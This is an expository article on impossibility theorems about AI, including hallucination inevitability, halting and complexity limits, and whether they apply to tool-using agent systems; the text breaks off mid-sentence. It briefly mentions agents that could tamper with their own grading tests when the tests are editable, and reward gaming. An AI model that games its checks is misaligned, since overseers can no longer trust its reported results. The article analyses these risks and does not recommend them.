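# When Impossibility Results about AI Stop Applying to Deployed Tool-Using Systems

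## What do impossibility theorems about AI assume?

An impossibility theorem, which physicists call a no-go theorem, is a mathematical proof that nothing meeting certain stated conditions can do a certain thing. The best-known example in computer science is Alan Turing's 1936 proof that some precisely stated problems have no general method of solution. In recent years researchers have proved several such theorems about artificial intelligence. According to some, every language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text) must sometimes hallucinate, or produce plausible but false output. According to others, nobody can infer a person's values from their behaviour alone, a system can game a reward it has learned, or no general procedure can certify a system as aligned (pursuing the goals people meant it to have).

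Most of these proofs describe a program that simply takes an input and returns an output. Companies now deploy AI systems that search the web, run code, ask users questions, keep notes between sessions and act on what they find. Whether a theorem applies to such a system depends on the premises of its proof, which are easy to overlook when people repeat only the conclusion.

### "For every" and "there exists"

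*Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* (2026), a review of results in physics, defines a no-go theorem as an argument that a set of assumptions is jointly incompatible with certain predictions. At least one assumption has to go, but the definition doesn't specify which. Dardashti (2021), in *No-Go Theorems*, divides such a result into a goal, the assumptions about the world, the mathematics that represents them, the framework of the proof, and sometimes background knowledge. The contradiction arises from all of these together, so logic alone doesn't require giving up the goal. *Haag as a How-To Theorem* (2023) compares the assumptions to the dials of a combination lock. Its example is Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no method of combining individual rankings into a group ranking has a certain list of attractive properties. An agency that needs a group ranking can't have all of those properties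 under the theorem's assumptions, but it can change an assumption or adjust its goal slightly.

Word order also matters. Suppose that for every pharmacy in a town there exists an hour of the week when it is shut. It doesn't follow that there exists an hour when every pharmacy is shut, because the hour can vary from one pharmacy to another. Someone who needs medicine at three in the morning may still find one open. Impossibility theorems about AI often have the form of the first statement: for every system of a certain kind, there exists an input on which it fails. A different system may handle that input correctly.

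### Computable functions, halting and oracles

Many of the proofs borrow from computability theory. A function is computable if some program halts with the right output on every input. Turing's idealised computer, now called a Turing machine, reads and writes symbols on an endless tape and has no time limit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines*, these two idealisations ensure that no function counts as uncomputable just because the machine lacks memory or time. They also make the negative results strong, because if the model captures what real computers do, no real computer can compute what a Turing machine can't. A language model running on ordinary hardware is a program, so these limits apply to it.

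The halting problem is to decide, for every program and every input, whether the program eventually stops or runs forever. Many cases are easy, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity* describes a hard one, in which a machine searches for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem and halts if it finds one. Mathematicians worked on the theorem for more than three centuries before Andrew Wiles proved it, which showed that this machine never halts.

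The proof that no program solves the halting problem is short. Suppose that a program $H$ did, so that $H(p, x)$ always returns "halts" or "loops", correctly, for program $p$ on input $x$. Use it to build a program $D$ that takes any program $p$, runs $H(p, p)$, and does the opposite: $D$ loops for ever if the result is "halts" and stops if the result is "loops". Now run $D$ on its own code. If $H(D, D)$ returns "halts", then $D$ loops. If it returns "loops", then $D$ halts. $H$ is wrong either way, so no such $H$ exists. (The technique is called diagonalisation, and the hallucination proofs use it as well.)

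$D$ depends on $H$, so a different checker might classify $D$ correctly but fail on some other program. For any single program and input, the answer is either "halts" or "loops", so a checker that always gives one of those answers gets that case right. No single checker can be right in all cases. Engineers routinely prove that particular programs halt, and Microsoft researchers built a tool that does so automatically for certain Windows device-driver routines. If memory is finite, the problem becomes solvable in principle, since a deterministic machine must either halt or return to an earlier state. This doesn't help much in practice, because a million on-off components already allow $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ states.

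Turing later considered machines that can consult an oracle, an imagined device that answers any question of one kind correctly in a single step. A program with a halting oracle can solve the halting problem for ordinary programs, but not for programs that consult the same oracle, because the proof above still works when both $H$ and $D$ can make oracle calls. A stronger oracle could settle those cases, but programs that consult it would have a harder halting problem that it couldn't solve. None of the tools that AI systems use is an oracle in this sense. A code interpreter is just another program, and a search engine returns text that may be false.

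### Worst cases and failure rates

A theorem of the form "for every system there exists a failing input" is a worst-case result. It proves that each system has such an input, but not how often that input comes up. The input could be a billion-character string that no one will ever type or the most common question of the day.

Failure rates have to be measured on a chosen set of tasks. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) used successful runs from several AI agents to identify the tools that different routes to a solution had in common. It then measured how often agents continued with tasks that had become infeasible. They wrongly continued between 23.5% and 73.9% of the time. A worst-case theorem wouldn't provide these rates, and a better agent could lower them substantially without contradicting the theorem.

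Worst cases still matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Computational Complexity Theory* remarks that worst-case complexity is often a more reliable measure of a problem's difficulty than average-case complexity, unless one makes fairly specific assumptions. Average-case complexity depends on a distribution of inputs, but a deployed system's inputs change over time, and some may come from an attacker looking for one that causes a failure.

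### Five sources of impossibility

Not every theorem in this area descends from the halting problem. Brcic and Yampolskiy, in their survey *Impossibility Results in AI*, sort the theorems by mechanism into five categories:

- Deduction covers the line of results that runs from Gödel and Turing. An example is the proof that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether running it would harm people, which follows from a generalisation of the halting result called Rice's theorem.
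- Indistinguishability arises when different hidden facts produce the same data. Different combinations of preferences and decision-making habits can lead a person to identical behaviour, so the behaviour alone doesn't reveal the preferences.
- Induction concerns learning from a limited number of cases. The "no free lunch" theorems show that, averaged over all possible problems, no learning method beats any other, so a learner that does well must have some built-in bias that happens to suit its problems.
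- Tradeoffs arise when several desirable properties can't all hold at once, as in Arrow's theorem.
- Intractability covers problems that are solvable in principle but cost too much. A neural network with a single hidden layer runs into exponential difficulty in learning parity, i.e. whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones.

Brcic and Yampolskiy add that some theorems are too specific, or have implicit assumptions that limit their application. They also think the deductive results rule out guarantees of 100% safety but leave probabilistic guarantees attainable. This is much weaker than concluding that "safety is impossible", though it doesn't settle how high a probability would be enough.

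### How a tool-using system works

A tool-using system consists of a language model, the tools it calls, its memory, the people it talks to and the software that checks its actions. The model itself only produces text. *SkVM* (2026) describes a harness as software that sits between the model and the outside world, registers the available tools, carries out the calls and controls how much of the conversation goes into the context (the text the model reads before producing its next output).

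Suppose a user asks whether upgrading a software library will break a program.

1. The harness assembles the context from the user's request, standing instructions, descriptions of the tools and any notes saved from earlier sessions.
2. The model reads the context and produces a message. This is either a final answer or a proposed call to a tool, e.g. a web search for the library's release notes.
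3. The harness runs the call, if its permissions allow it.
4. The harness appends the result to the context. In the design that *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) sets out, it also compacts the context when that has grown too long.
5. The model reads the longer context and produces another message, perhaps a command that runs the program's tests. The loop repeats until the model delivers an answer or the system reaches a limit on steps.

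Human replies and checks enter by the same route. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026), which applies the loop to robots, treats asking the user a question as a tool. It also treats evaluating the work as a tool, but the model doesn't choose whether evaluation happens. The agent in *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (2026) translates mathematics into Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs, and continues until an outside checker, the Lean compiler, reports success or the agent runs out of steps. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026) lists what the loop can do after a failed test, including revising the work, returning to an earlier state, asking for help and stopping.

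A little notation makes it easier to see where the theorems' premises bear on all this. Write $M$ for the model, $h_t$ for the context at step $t$, $w_t$ for the state of the outside world and $E$ for the harness's execution of a call. Leaving compaction aside, each turn of the loop is

$$m_t = M(h_t), \qquad (r_t, w_{t+1}) = E(m_t, w_t), \qquad h_{t+1} = h_t + m_t + r_t,$$

where $m_t$ is the model's message, $r_t$ is the result that comes back, and the plus signs mean appending text.

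### Three assumptions

Under the closed-model assumption, the model answers from its trained parameters and the prompt alone, so the answer is $M(h_0)$ and no results $r_t$ arrive. Tool results break this assumption, and so do notes from earlier sessions if the theorem's prompt doesn't include them. But each call $M(h_t)$ still satisfies it, because the model uses only its parameters and the text it is given. A theorem about what a model can do with any prompt therefore applies at every turn of the loop, while a theorem about what a model can know from its training is much more likely to stop applying.

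The fixed-oracle assumption is that the source of truth or feedback is settled in advance and the system can't affect it. ("Oracle" has a looser meaning here than in computability theory and can include a fallible judge.) The relevant parts of the loop are the checks, the human replies and the term $w_{t+1}$, because an action can change what the next check examines. The Lean compiler comes close to satisfying the assumption if the agent can't modify the compiler. Tests in a folder that the agent can edit don't satisfy it, and neither does a user whose opinion shifts in response to the agent's messages. Breaking the assumption can help, because a user can revise a badly worded instruction after seeing a draft, but it also lets a system tamper with its own grade.

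Under the no-interaction assumption, the system receives its data passively and can't ask questions, run tests or get corrections. In a tool-using system, the model chooses $m_t$, and $r_t$ depends on $m_t$, so the system partly chooses what evidence it will see. Turing already distinguished his automatic machines from "choice machines", which wait for a decision from outside. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a fierce debate in the early 2000s over whether interaction changes what machines can compute. Some more recent work argues only that Turing machines are a poor model of interactive computing. The debate matters less for most of the AI theorems than it might seem, because asking a user or searching the web gives the system new information, whether or not it adds computing power.

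Whether each of the three assumptions holds depends on the deployment. The same model can satisfy them all with its tools switched off and violate them all when it uses tools in a code repository.

### What can happen when a theorem meets such a system

One possibility is that the system doesn't satisfy one of the theorem's premises. Dardashti recounts an example from physics. In 1967 Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula proved that the symmetries of space and time can't combine, except trivially, with the internal symmetries of particles. Research on combining them largely stopped. Within a few years, three groups with other aims had combined them using a more general kind of algebra than the proof allowed for, and their original papers didn't mention the theorem. The proof's assumption about the kind of algebra wasn't among the five conditions Coleman and Mandula had listed. A false premise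 removes the proof of impossibility, but someone still has to show that the system can do the thing in question, as those three groups did.

The premises can also hold while the conclusion concerns something harmless. A proof that rules out a goal doesn't automatically rule out a weaker one. *Reconsidering No-Go Theorems from a Practical Perspective* (Cuffaro 2015) makes this point about John Bell's theorem, which excludes a certain kind of causal account of nature. It argues that certain results of this type "have no force" when the question is which physical systems people can build to reproduce quantum statistics by classical means. A forum question about AI, *Searching for Impossibility Results or No-Go Theorems for provable safety*, makes a similar complaint. It asks for something more targeted than the survey of impossibility results, and notes that a theorem showing that one can't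 verify all possible proofs does little to settle which constrained systems one can verify. This seems right, but one still has to show that the conclusion is harmless. For example, an error on a string that no user would type is not harmless if an attacker can supply that string.

An impossibility theorem about a model may also apply to the larger system made of the model and its tools. If the theorem requires only that the system be a program, it does apply, because the model, the harness and the software tools together are also a program. Extra tapes don't enlarge the set of functions a Turing machine can compute, and for this purpose a memory file or a code interpreter is more tape. The larger system must therefore also have a case where it fails, though it may be a different and more obscure case than the model's.

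Web pages and human replies are harder to fit into the theorems' model of computation, because they carry information that no program in the system computed. One option is to treat their source as an oracle. Diagonalisation then works against the combined system, as it does against programs with a halting oracle, so the theorem applies again. But the problem it produces may be even further from anything a user would ask, in which case the theorem's conclusion would not matter in practice.

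## Do tools escape the proof that every model must hallucinate?

In *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli proved that every language model must hallucinate, whatever its architecture, training data or prompt. A survey, *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025), takes this to mean that in practice developers can reduce and manage hallucination but not eliminate it, and that they need retrieval and human intervention because models can't fully correct themselves.

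This advice assumes that retrieval and human help escape the theorem. They can, because a search engine or a person can supply information about the correct answer, which blocks the proof for the questions that the information covers. A calculator or a code interpreter does not escape it, because each is a program, and the proof also applies to the model and the program together. But the theorem has little to do with how often systems err, with or without tools.

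### What counts as a hallucination

Xu and colleagues work in a "formal world", which consists of a ground truth function $f$ that assigns exactly one correct output $f(s)$ to every input string $s$. A language model $h$ is a total computable function, i.e. a program that halts with some output on every input. It trains on a stream of examples $(s_0, f(s_0)), (s_1, f(s_1)), \dots$, and $h^{[i]}$ is the model after $i$ of them. The model hallucinates with respect to $f$ if

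$$\forall i \;\, \exists s : \; h^{[i]}(s) \neq f(s).$$

In words, at every stage of training the model's output differs from $f$ on at least one input. A model is free of hallucination only if it reaches a stage where it gets every input right.

This definition is much broader than the usual one, "plausible but false". An implausible answer counts, and so does a correct answer in the wrong words, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" can't both be $f(s)$. "I don't know" also counts as an error, unless it is the string that $f$ assigns. Bowen Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, objects that many sentences can express the same meaning and that admitting ignorance isn't simply a wrong answer.

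Xu and colleagues partly concede this in their discussion. They write that a model that never answers never hallucinates, but that once a model answers a question from outside its training data, that answer is wrong in some formal world. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* rejects the claim of inevitability "because language models can abstain when uncertain". The two claims don't contradict each other, since they use different definitions of an error.

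### Three models and three questions

The proof uses diagonalisation, like the proof that the halting problem is undecidable. Suppose a list contains three models, which answer three questions as follows.

| | Is 7 prime? | Is 9 prime? | Is 11 prime? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model 1 | yes | **yes** | no |
| Model 2 | no | no | **yes** |
| Constructed truth $f$ | no | no | no |

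We construct $f$ by going down the diagonal (in bold) and changing each answer. Model 0 answers "yes" to the question about 7, so $f$ assigns "no". Model 1 answers "yes" about 9 and Model 2 answers "yes" about 11, so $f$ assigns "no" to both of those questions. Each model therefore differs from $f$ on at least one question.

Theorem 1 extends this to an infinite table. It covers any computably enumerable set of models, meaning a set whose members some program can list one after another. Each model gets a separate row for every stage of its training, the columns are all possible input strings, and

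$$f(s_i) = \Delta(\hat{h}_i(s_i)),$$

where $\hat{h}_i$ is the model stage in row $i$ and $\Delta$ is a computable function that always returns a different string from the one it receives. Row $i$ errs on $s_i$, for every $i$. The function $f$ is computable, because a program can find row $i$, run it on $s_i$ and change the output.

The construction can define $f$ from the trained models' answers without circularity, even though the models train on examples of $f$. The model in row $k$ has trained on at most $k$ examples, all about questions before $s_k$, and the construction has already fixed $f$ on those questions when it reaches $s_k$.

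Theorem 2 strengthens the conclusion from one error to infinitely many. It requires $f(s_i)$ to differ from every answer to $s_i$ in rows 0 through $i$. In the small table, Models 0 and 1 answer "no" and "yes" to the question about 9, so the constructed truth must be a third string, such as "maybe", and the same goes for 11. This guarantees that Model 0 is wrong on all three questions, Model 1 on at least the last two and Model 2 on at least the last. In the infinite table, Model $k$ is wrong on every question from $s_k$ onwards.

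Theorem 3 applies these results to a list that contains a single model. For every computable model, there is a computable truth that the model gets wrong on infinitely many inputs, at every stage of its training. Xu and colleagues conclude that no model can prevent itself from hallucinating. A model that is asked to reason step by step or check its own work is still a computable function, so the theorem still applies.

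### A truth chosen after the answers

Model 0's answers are all correct by the ordinary standard, since 7 and 11 are prime and 9 isn't. It hallucinates only with respect to a function that makes "no" the correct answer to "Is 7 prime?". The proof can use such a function because it treats questions as strings without meaning.

Theorem 3 says that for every model there is a computable truth that the model gets wrong. It would be false to say that every model gets the same computable truth wrong, because if $f$ is computable, some program computes it, and that program, taken as a model, never errs about $f$. In an appendix, Xu and colleagues prove the stronger positive result that, for any computably enumerable set of total computable functions, a single model can learn each function in the set perfectly from a finite number of examples. So the theorem doesn't show that any model errs about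 arithmetic, Danish tax law or any other particular truth fixed beforehand.

Theorem 1 comes closer to doing so, because every model on the list fails on the same $f$. Xu and colleagues note that all existing language models run in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length) and that one list contains every such model. But if the list includes every polynomial-time program, no polynomial-time program computes this $f$, so the obstacle is running time, which is a separate limit.

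Another theorem in the paper shows that the errors need have little to do with how hard a question is. It concerns orderings, such as a ranking of films or a sequence of dates. After a model has learned how the first $2n$ items compare, it is asked whether item $s_{2n+1}$ comes before item $s_{2n}$. The correct order is then defined as the opposite of the model's answer. The training data didn't determine this order, so the model could only guess. With a real ranking of films, a system that looked up the list would be right.

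Xu and colleagues argue that the formal world is part of the real world, so real models can't avoid hallucination either. This works only for a model that has to handle every computable truth, which they call a "general problem solver". They also describe it as a direct corollary that, without external aids, nobody can use language models automatically for safety-critical decisions. That doesn't follow, because a model that hallucinates on some computable truth might still get every input right on one narrow task. The good reasons for caution about such uses come from observed errors, not from Theorem 3.

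Some truths that are fixed in advance do defeat every model, but they aren't computable. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*, points out the classical result that a program that must answer yes or no to every question of the form "Does this program halt?" gets some of them wrong. If the program may also abstain, the limit is instead on coverage. For any consistent formal theory of arithmetic to which Gödel's incompleteness theorem applies, no program that always halts can answer "yes" to every statement that the theory proves and "no" to every statement that it refutes. A program that searched for a proof and a refutation at the same time would eventually find whichever exists, but it would run forever on statements that the theory leaves open. With a time limit, it would have to abstain on some statements that a longer search would have settled.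 Imamura stresses that this is a worst-case result and doesn't estimate hallucination rates.

### Retrieval as an oracle

Xu and colleagues themselves argue that a model with tools such as search engines, code interpreters and calculators receives information about $f$ from outside its training samples, so "Theorem 3 is inapplicable herein". They think such tools could be effective in the formal world, but leave open how well they would scale to real tasks.

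In *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary*, Shi, Xi and colleagues (2025) try to turn this remark into a theorem. They treat retrieval as an oracle $\mathcal{O}$ in the computability-theoretic sense. Their "oracle escape" theorem states that there is a truth $f_\mathcal{O}$ on which every standard model hallucinates but a model with access to the oracle never does.

Shi and colleagues define the truth as whatever the oracle replies, $f_\mathcal{O}(s) = \{\mathcal{O}(s)\}$. To show that standard models fail, their proof takes a model $h$ and constructs an input $s^*$ that asks about $h$'s own output on $s^*$. If the output is $y$, the proof defines the oracle's reply as "The answer is not $y$", so $h$ is wrong. (As written, the oracle depends on the model, although the theorem claims one truth for all models. Giving each model its own question would repair this.) To show that the augmented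 model succeeds, the proof builds a system that passes every question to the oracle and copies the reply, which is correct by definition.

So the escape follows from the definition. It would apply to a search engine only if everything it returned counted as true. That is nearly the case for a few questions, such as what cell B12 of the user's spreadsheet contains. It isn't for most, because a page can be out of date, mistaken or about someone else with the same name, and the model can also misread a correct page. Diagonalisation can still defeat the augmented model too. If the truth were $\Delta(\mathcal{O}(s))$, a string that always differs from the oracle's reply, a system that copies the replies would be wrong every time.

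The experiment in the same paper shows how far retrieval is from an oracle. Shi and colleagues gave the language model Mistral-7B a collection of invented scientific facts, which it couldn't have learned in training, and tested it on 1,000 queries. With retrieval, it answered 98.6% correctly, but only 76.5% when the data contained 15% noise. A hybrid system, which also trained the model on facts that came up often, scored 96.5% without the noise and 92.3% with it. Retrieval helped the model with facts it had never seen, but an oracle, which noise can't corrupt, would have scored 100% in both conditions.

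### A model with a calculator is still a program

Suppose every tool is a program that always halts, and the harness ends the loop after at most $T$ steps. The loop then runs finitely many operations, each of which halts, so the function $S$ from the question to the final answer is total and computable. This makes $S$ a "language model" under Xu and colleagues' definition. By Theorem 3, there is a truth $f_S$ that $S$ gets wrong on infinitely many questions.

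Xu and colleagues reason the same way about ensembles of models. They write that an ensemble is essentially a single model, so Theorem 3 applies to it. A model with a calculator is likewise a single program, so their remark that the theorem does not apply to tools is too broad.

If Model 2 in the table above gets a program that tests whether a number is prime, its answers change from "no, no, yes" to "yes, no, yes", which are all correct by the ordinary standard. Its answer on the diagonal is still "yes", so the constructed truth doesn't change. Compared with that truth, Model 2 was wrong only about 11 before, and now it is also wrong about 7. The tool has corrected an arithmetic mistake but added a "hallucination" in the theorem's sense.

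Tools that never halt and random sampling matter little here. In the agent loop defined in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026), a tool that never halts leaves the run stuck. A time limit on each call prevents this, and a system that never answers a question hasn't matched $f$ on it anyway. Language models also usually choose their words partly at random. Franco and Gershenson point out that these random choices can be treated as extra input to a deterministic system, so sampling adds no computational power.

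Xu and colleagues use "guardrails" to mean constraints that keep a model's output within human values, ethics and the law. If guardrails are programs, they become part of $S$ too. They can stop a bad answer from reaching anyone, which is often what matters, but a blocked answer is still an error under the theorem's definition because it isn't $f(s)$.

Memory and tools can still greatly enlarge what a system computes, up to the limit that applies to all programs. Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* that no single transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, can do arithmetic on expressions of unlimited length if its numerical precision is fixed and finite. But a loop of such transformers with a memory and some simple tools can reproduce any Turing machine.

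Qiao and colleagues also tested models on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with between 1 and 30 operations. The tools only looked up and replaced parts of an expression, while the model did the arithmetic. GLM4.5-air's accuracy rose from 72.9% when it answered in one go to 83.4% in the loop, and on the longest expressions the loop led by 35 percentage points. On short ones the loop sometimes did no better or slightly worse, since every extra step is another chance to make a mistake. Theorem 3 applies equally to both setups, so it can't explain the difference between them.

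### Live data and human replies

If a system's only tools are programs that always halt, its answer still depends only on the question. With live data, it can also depend on when the question is asked. The correct answer to "Is the 14:10 train running late?" varies from day to day, so no function of the question alone can give it.

Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, prove a simple limit on models that see only the question. Their example is "What did Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study conclude about mitochondrial decay?" In one possible world the study exists and an honest model reports its conclusion, $r$. In another there is no such study and an honest model abstains. A model that sees only the question $q$ responds with the same probabilities in both worlds. To behave honestly in each with probability at least $1-\epsilon$, it would need

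$$\pi(r \mid q) \geq 1-\epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad \pi(\text{abstain} \mid q) \geq 1-\epsilon,$$

where $\pi$ gives the probability of each response. The two probabilities would add up to at least $2(1-\epsilon)$, which is more than 1 whenever $\epsilon < 1/2$, so no such model exists. Nobody had to build a truth out of the model's own answers here. Two ordinary states of the world were enough, which makes this a better account of why closed models fail on such questions than Theorem 3 is.

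Retrieved documents can differ between the two worlds, so a system that reads them can respond differently in each, and this particular limit no longer applies. Mason and Anand argue that the difficulty is then in checking the output. A supervisor who lacks the resources to verify a citation sees the same text whether the citation is real or invented, so can't reward the model for telling the two apart.

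Live information can also block the diagonal proof. The proof picks $f(s_i)$ after the system's answer to $s_i$ is already settled. Now suppose that the system looks $s_i$ up in a reference work that correctly lists $f(s_i)$, and copies the entry. If the proof picks a different value for $f(s_i)$, the entry changes and so does the system's answer. There is no value left for the proof to pick that the system would miss. Xu and colleagues are right that Theorem 3 is inapplicable in this case. (If the entries stayed fixed while the proof varied $f$, diagonalisation would work again, as it does with a halting oracle, but only by making a correct entry false.)

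This holds only for questions that the source covers. Let $C$ be the set of questions whose correct answers the system can get from its training data or its sources, and suppose that neither carries any information about the truth on other questions. Fix $f$ on $C$. The system's answer to any question outside $C$ depends only on what is already fixed, so we can choose $f$ to differ from that answer. The resulting truth agrees with everything the system has read, but the system gets every question outside $C$ wrong. It could avoid these errors only by abstaining, and only if abstention doesn't count as an error.

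Human replies work the same way, and how much they help depends on the question. A user's reply nearly settles which of two meetings they want to move, but the same user's reply about whether two drugs interact is only further evidence, and possibly poor evidence.

### Infinitely many errors with a tiny probability

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, argue that diagonal arguments can't explain the practical failures of language models at all. They allow each input $s$ a whole set of acceptable outputs, $F_0(s)$, and define the hallucination probability of a model $h$ as

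$$\mathrm{HP}_\mu(h) = \Pr(h(S) \notin F_0(S)),$$

where the question $S$ comes from a probability distribution $\mu$.

They first strengthen the negative result by showing that there is a single $F_0$ on which every computable model errs infinitely often. This is more worrying than having a different truth for each model, but $F_0$ can't be computable. If a program could find an acceptable output for every input, that program would itself be a model that never erred.

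They then prove that, for any $F_0$ that gives every input at least one acceptable output and any distribution $\mu$, a certain training method can make the hallucination probability arbitrarily small. The method needs enough training data, every answer in that data must be acceptable, and the training questions must come independently from the same distribution as the questions the model will face later. Knowing in advance how much data is enough also requires a guarantee that long inputs are rare, in the form of a minimum share of inputs up to each length. Even without this guarantee, more data reduces the probability towards zero.

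A small example shows why the two results are compatible. Number the possible questions 1, 2, 3 and so on, and suppose that question $i$ comes up with probability $1/2^i$, so half of all users ask question 1, a quarter ask question 2, and so on. A model that answers only the first ten correctly gets infinitely many questions wrong, but users ask one of them only $1/2^{10}$ of the time, or about 0.1%. If the model learns ten more answers, its error rate falls to about one in a million, although it still gets infinitely many questions wrong.

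The training method in the proof is about as crude as this example. It memorises every question and answer in the training data, and returns an empty string for anything else. If the alphabet has 27 symbols and at most 0.5% of questions are longer than 20 characters, the bound in the proof requires about $1.7 \times 10^{34}$ examples to get the hallucination probability below 1% with 99% confidence. Suzuki and colleagues also prove that, without assumptions about the structure of language, no method can avoid exponential growth in the data required in the worst case. They don't suggest that real models need this much data. They argue that when real models hallucinate too much, the cause lies in the data or the algorithm. This seems right, but it doesn't follow that fixing either is practical.

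Bowen Xu raises a different objection to the infinite set of inputs. Real systems accept inputs only up to some maximum length, so they have finitely many possible inputs and can't err on infinitely many. With enough data and resources, training could in theory cover every possible input.

Xu disagrees with Suzuki and colleagues mainly about whether later questions will resemble the training data. Xu accepts that hallucinations can become rare when the two are similar, but argues that a system in an open world has no guarantee of this. Some errors then come from changes in the world, such as a country moving its capital. Xu classes these as outdated knowledge, not hallucination, and a search engine can often correct them. Others come from reasonable generalisations that turn out to be false. Xu argues that training a second model to detect these doesn't solve the problem, because the detector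 also has to generalise to new cases.

This is an argument about induction, and it implies nothing about how frequent the errors will be. But it identifies the condition that a tool-using system is most likely to break. Each tool result becomes part of the model's next input, so a new tool, a redesigned website or an attacker can suddenly change the distribution of inputs. In the numbered example, if half of all questions came from beyond number 10, the error rate would rise from 0.1% to 50% without any change in the model.

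## Are some tasks too complex for any agent built on a language model?

The theorem that every model must hallucinate doesn't assume any limit on how long a model runs. Real systems have to stop at some point, and *Hallucination Stations* (Sikka and Sikka, 2025) bases an impossibility argument on this. It argues that a language model does a limited amount of computation on a prompt of a given length, so neither the model nor an agent built on it can correctly carry out a task that needs more. It also argues that such agents can't in general check each other's work.

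Some tasks are too complex for any system to complete in a given amount of time. But the proof covers only the computation in a single pass through the model, while an agent can make billions of passes and run other programs. If we include those passes and programs, the remaining limits apply to all software.

### The cost of one pass

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In one pass, a model takes in $N$ tokens and predicts the next one. To do this, a transformer represents each token as a list of $d$ numbers and compares the tokens with one another. The comparisons take about $N^2 \cdot d$ operations. Sikka and Sikka treat $O(N^2 \cdot d)$ as the number of operations in the whole pass, where the $O$ means that constant factors don't count.

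This cost depends on the length of the prompt and not on its difficulty. Sikka and Sikka measured it on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model. Given any prompt of 17 tokens, it performed 109,243,372,873 operations. One such prompt asked for a detailed explanation of renewable energy, and another asked for a number whose square is four times its double minus twelve. (Both 2 and 6 work.)

Sikka and Sikka's Theorem 1 states that if a prompt of length $N$ contains a task of complexity $O(n^3)$ or higher, where $n < N$, a language model, or an agent based on one, "will unavoidably hallucinate in its response". They count a correct answer as a hallucination if the model reached it by accident. Their examples of tasks beyond the limit include multiplying matrices, finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network, and listing every possible string of $k$ tokens.

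The proof cites the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) describes the theorem as showing that some problems a Turing machine can solve in slightly more than $t(n)$ steps can't be solved in $t(n)$ steps. The standard proof of the theorem uses diagonalisation again, this time against every machine that stays within the time limit.

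So some problems can be solved in cubic time but not in quadratic time. The theorem doesn't imply that matrix multiplication is one of them. The schoolbook method takes about $n^3$ operations, but the best known exponent is below 2.372 (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*). Sikka and Sikka treat the running time of one method as the complexity of the task.

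The comparison of $n$ with $N$ also undermines the example. A prompt containing two $n \times n$ matrices has $2n^2$ numbers in it, so $N$ is at least $2n^2$ and $N^2$ is at least $4n^4$. One pass over that prompt takes more operations than the schoolbook method. Counting operations therefore can't prove that the model will get the product wrong, though it still may, because it has to perform the right operations in the right order.

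There is a better argument about single passes. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, describe earlier proofs that a transformer which answers immediately can only solve problems in a fairly small class called TC⁰. Roughly, these are problems that a circuit can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input is. A transformer also has a fixed number of layers, so a long chain of steps that depend on one another doesn't fit into one pass. An example is to decide whether one can get from one point to another in a large network of one-way streets. (That this problem lies outside TC⁰ is a widely held conjecture.)

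### Each written token costs another pass

A model that writes 1,000 tokens makes about 1,000 passes, and each pass uses the tokens already written. Researchers call the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer a chain of thought. Theorem 1 counts the computation in only one pass, so it describes a model whose first token must be its answer. This is even stricter than the closed-model assumption, which allows the model to write any number of tokens.

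Merrill and Sabharwal worked out what the extra passes add. Let $\mathsf{TIME}(t(n))$ be the problems that a Turing machine can solve in about $t(n)$ steps on inputs of length $n$, and $\mathsf{CoT}(t(n))$ the problems that some transformer can solve by writing about $t(n)$ intermediate tokens. They proved that

$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \widetilde{\mathsf{TIME}}(t(n)^2 + n^2),$$

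where the tilde means that logarithmic factors don't count.

The left-hand part comes from a construction in which the transformer uses its own text as the machine's tape. Each token records one step of the machine: its new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. The next step depends on the symbol at the machine's current position. The transformer adds up the recorded moves to find that position, then looks back for the most recent token that recorded a symbol there.

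The gain depends on how many tokens the model may write:

- With a number of tokens proportional to the logarithm of the input's length, the transformer gains little. Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete reasoning problem where so few steps would help.
- With a number proportional to the length itself, it can simulate any finite-state machine, i.e. a machine with a fixed number of internal states and no tape.
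- With a number proportional to the square of the length, it can solve the one-way-street problem.
- If the number can be any fixed power of the length, transformers solve exactly the problems in P, the class that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time.

With no limit at all, as *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) recounts, they can simulate any Turing machine.

These results are about idealised transformers. The construction uses a simplified form of attention and numerical precision that grows slowly with the length of the run, whereas Qiao and colleagues held precision fixed in their negative result. The construction proves only that suitable parameters exist, and training may not find them. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that running a polynomial number of passes through a large transformer is "likely intractable in practice".

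Sikka and Sikka do consider reasoning models, which write many tokens before they answer. They say that "intuitively" they don't believe these models escape the limit, and leave a rigorous analysis to later work. One of their reasons is that each step still has the same limited complexity. But a single step of a Turing machine is far simpler than a pass through a transformer, and enough of those steps can compute anything computable. Their other reason is that the token budget is far too small for many complex tasks. This is a much better point, and Le and colleagues have since proved a precise version of it. For any reasonable budget $r(n) \geq n$ and any $\varepsilon > 0$,

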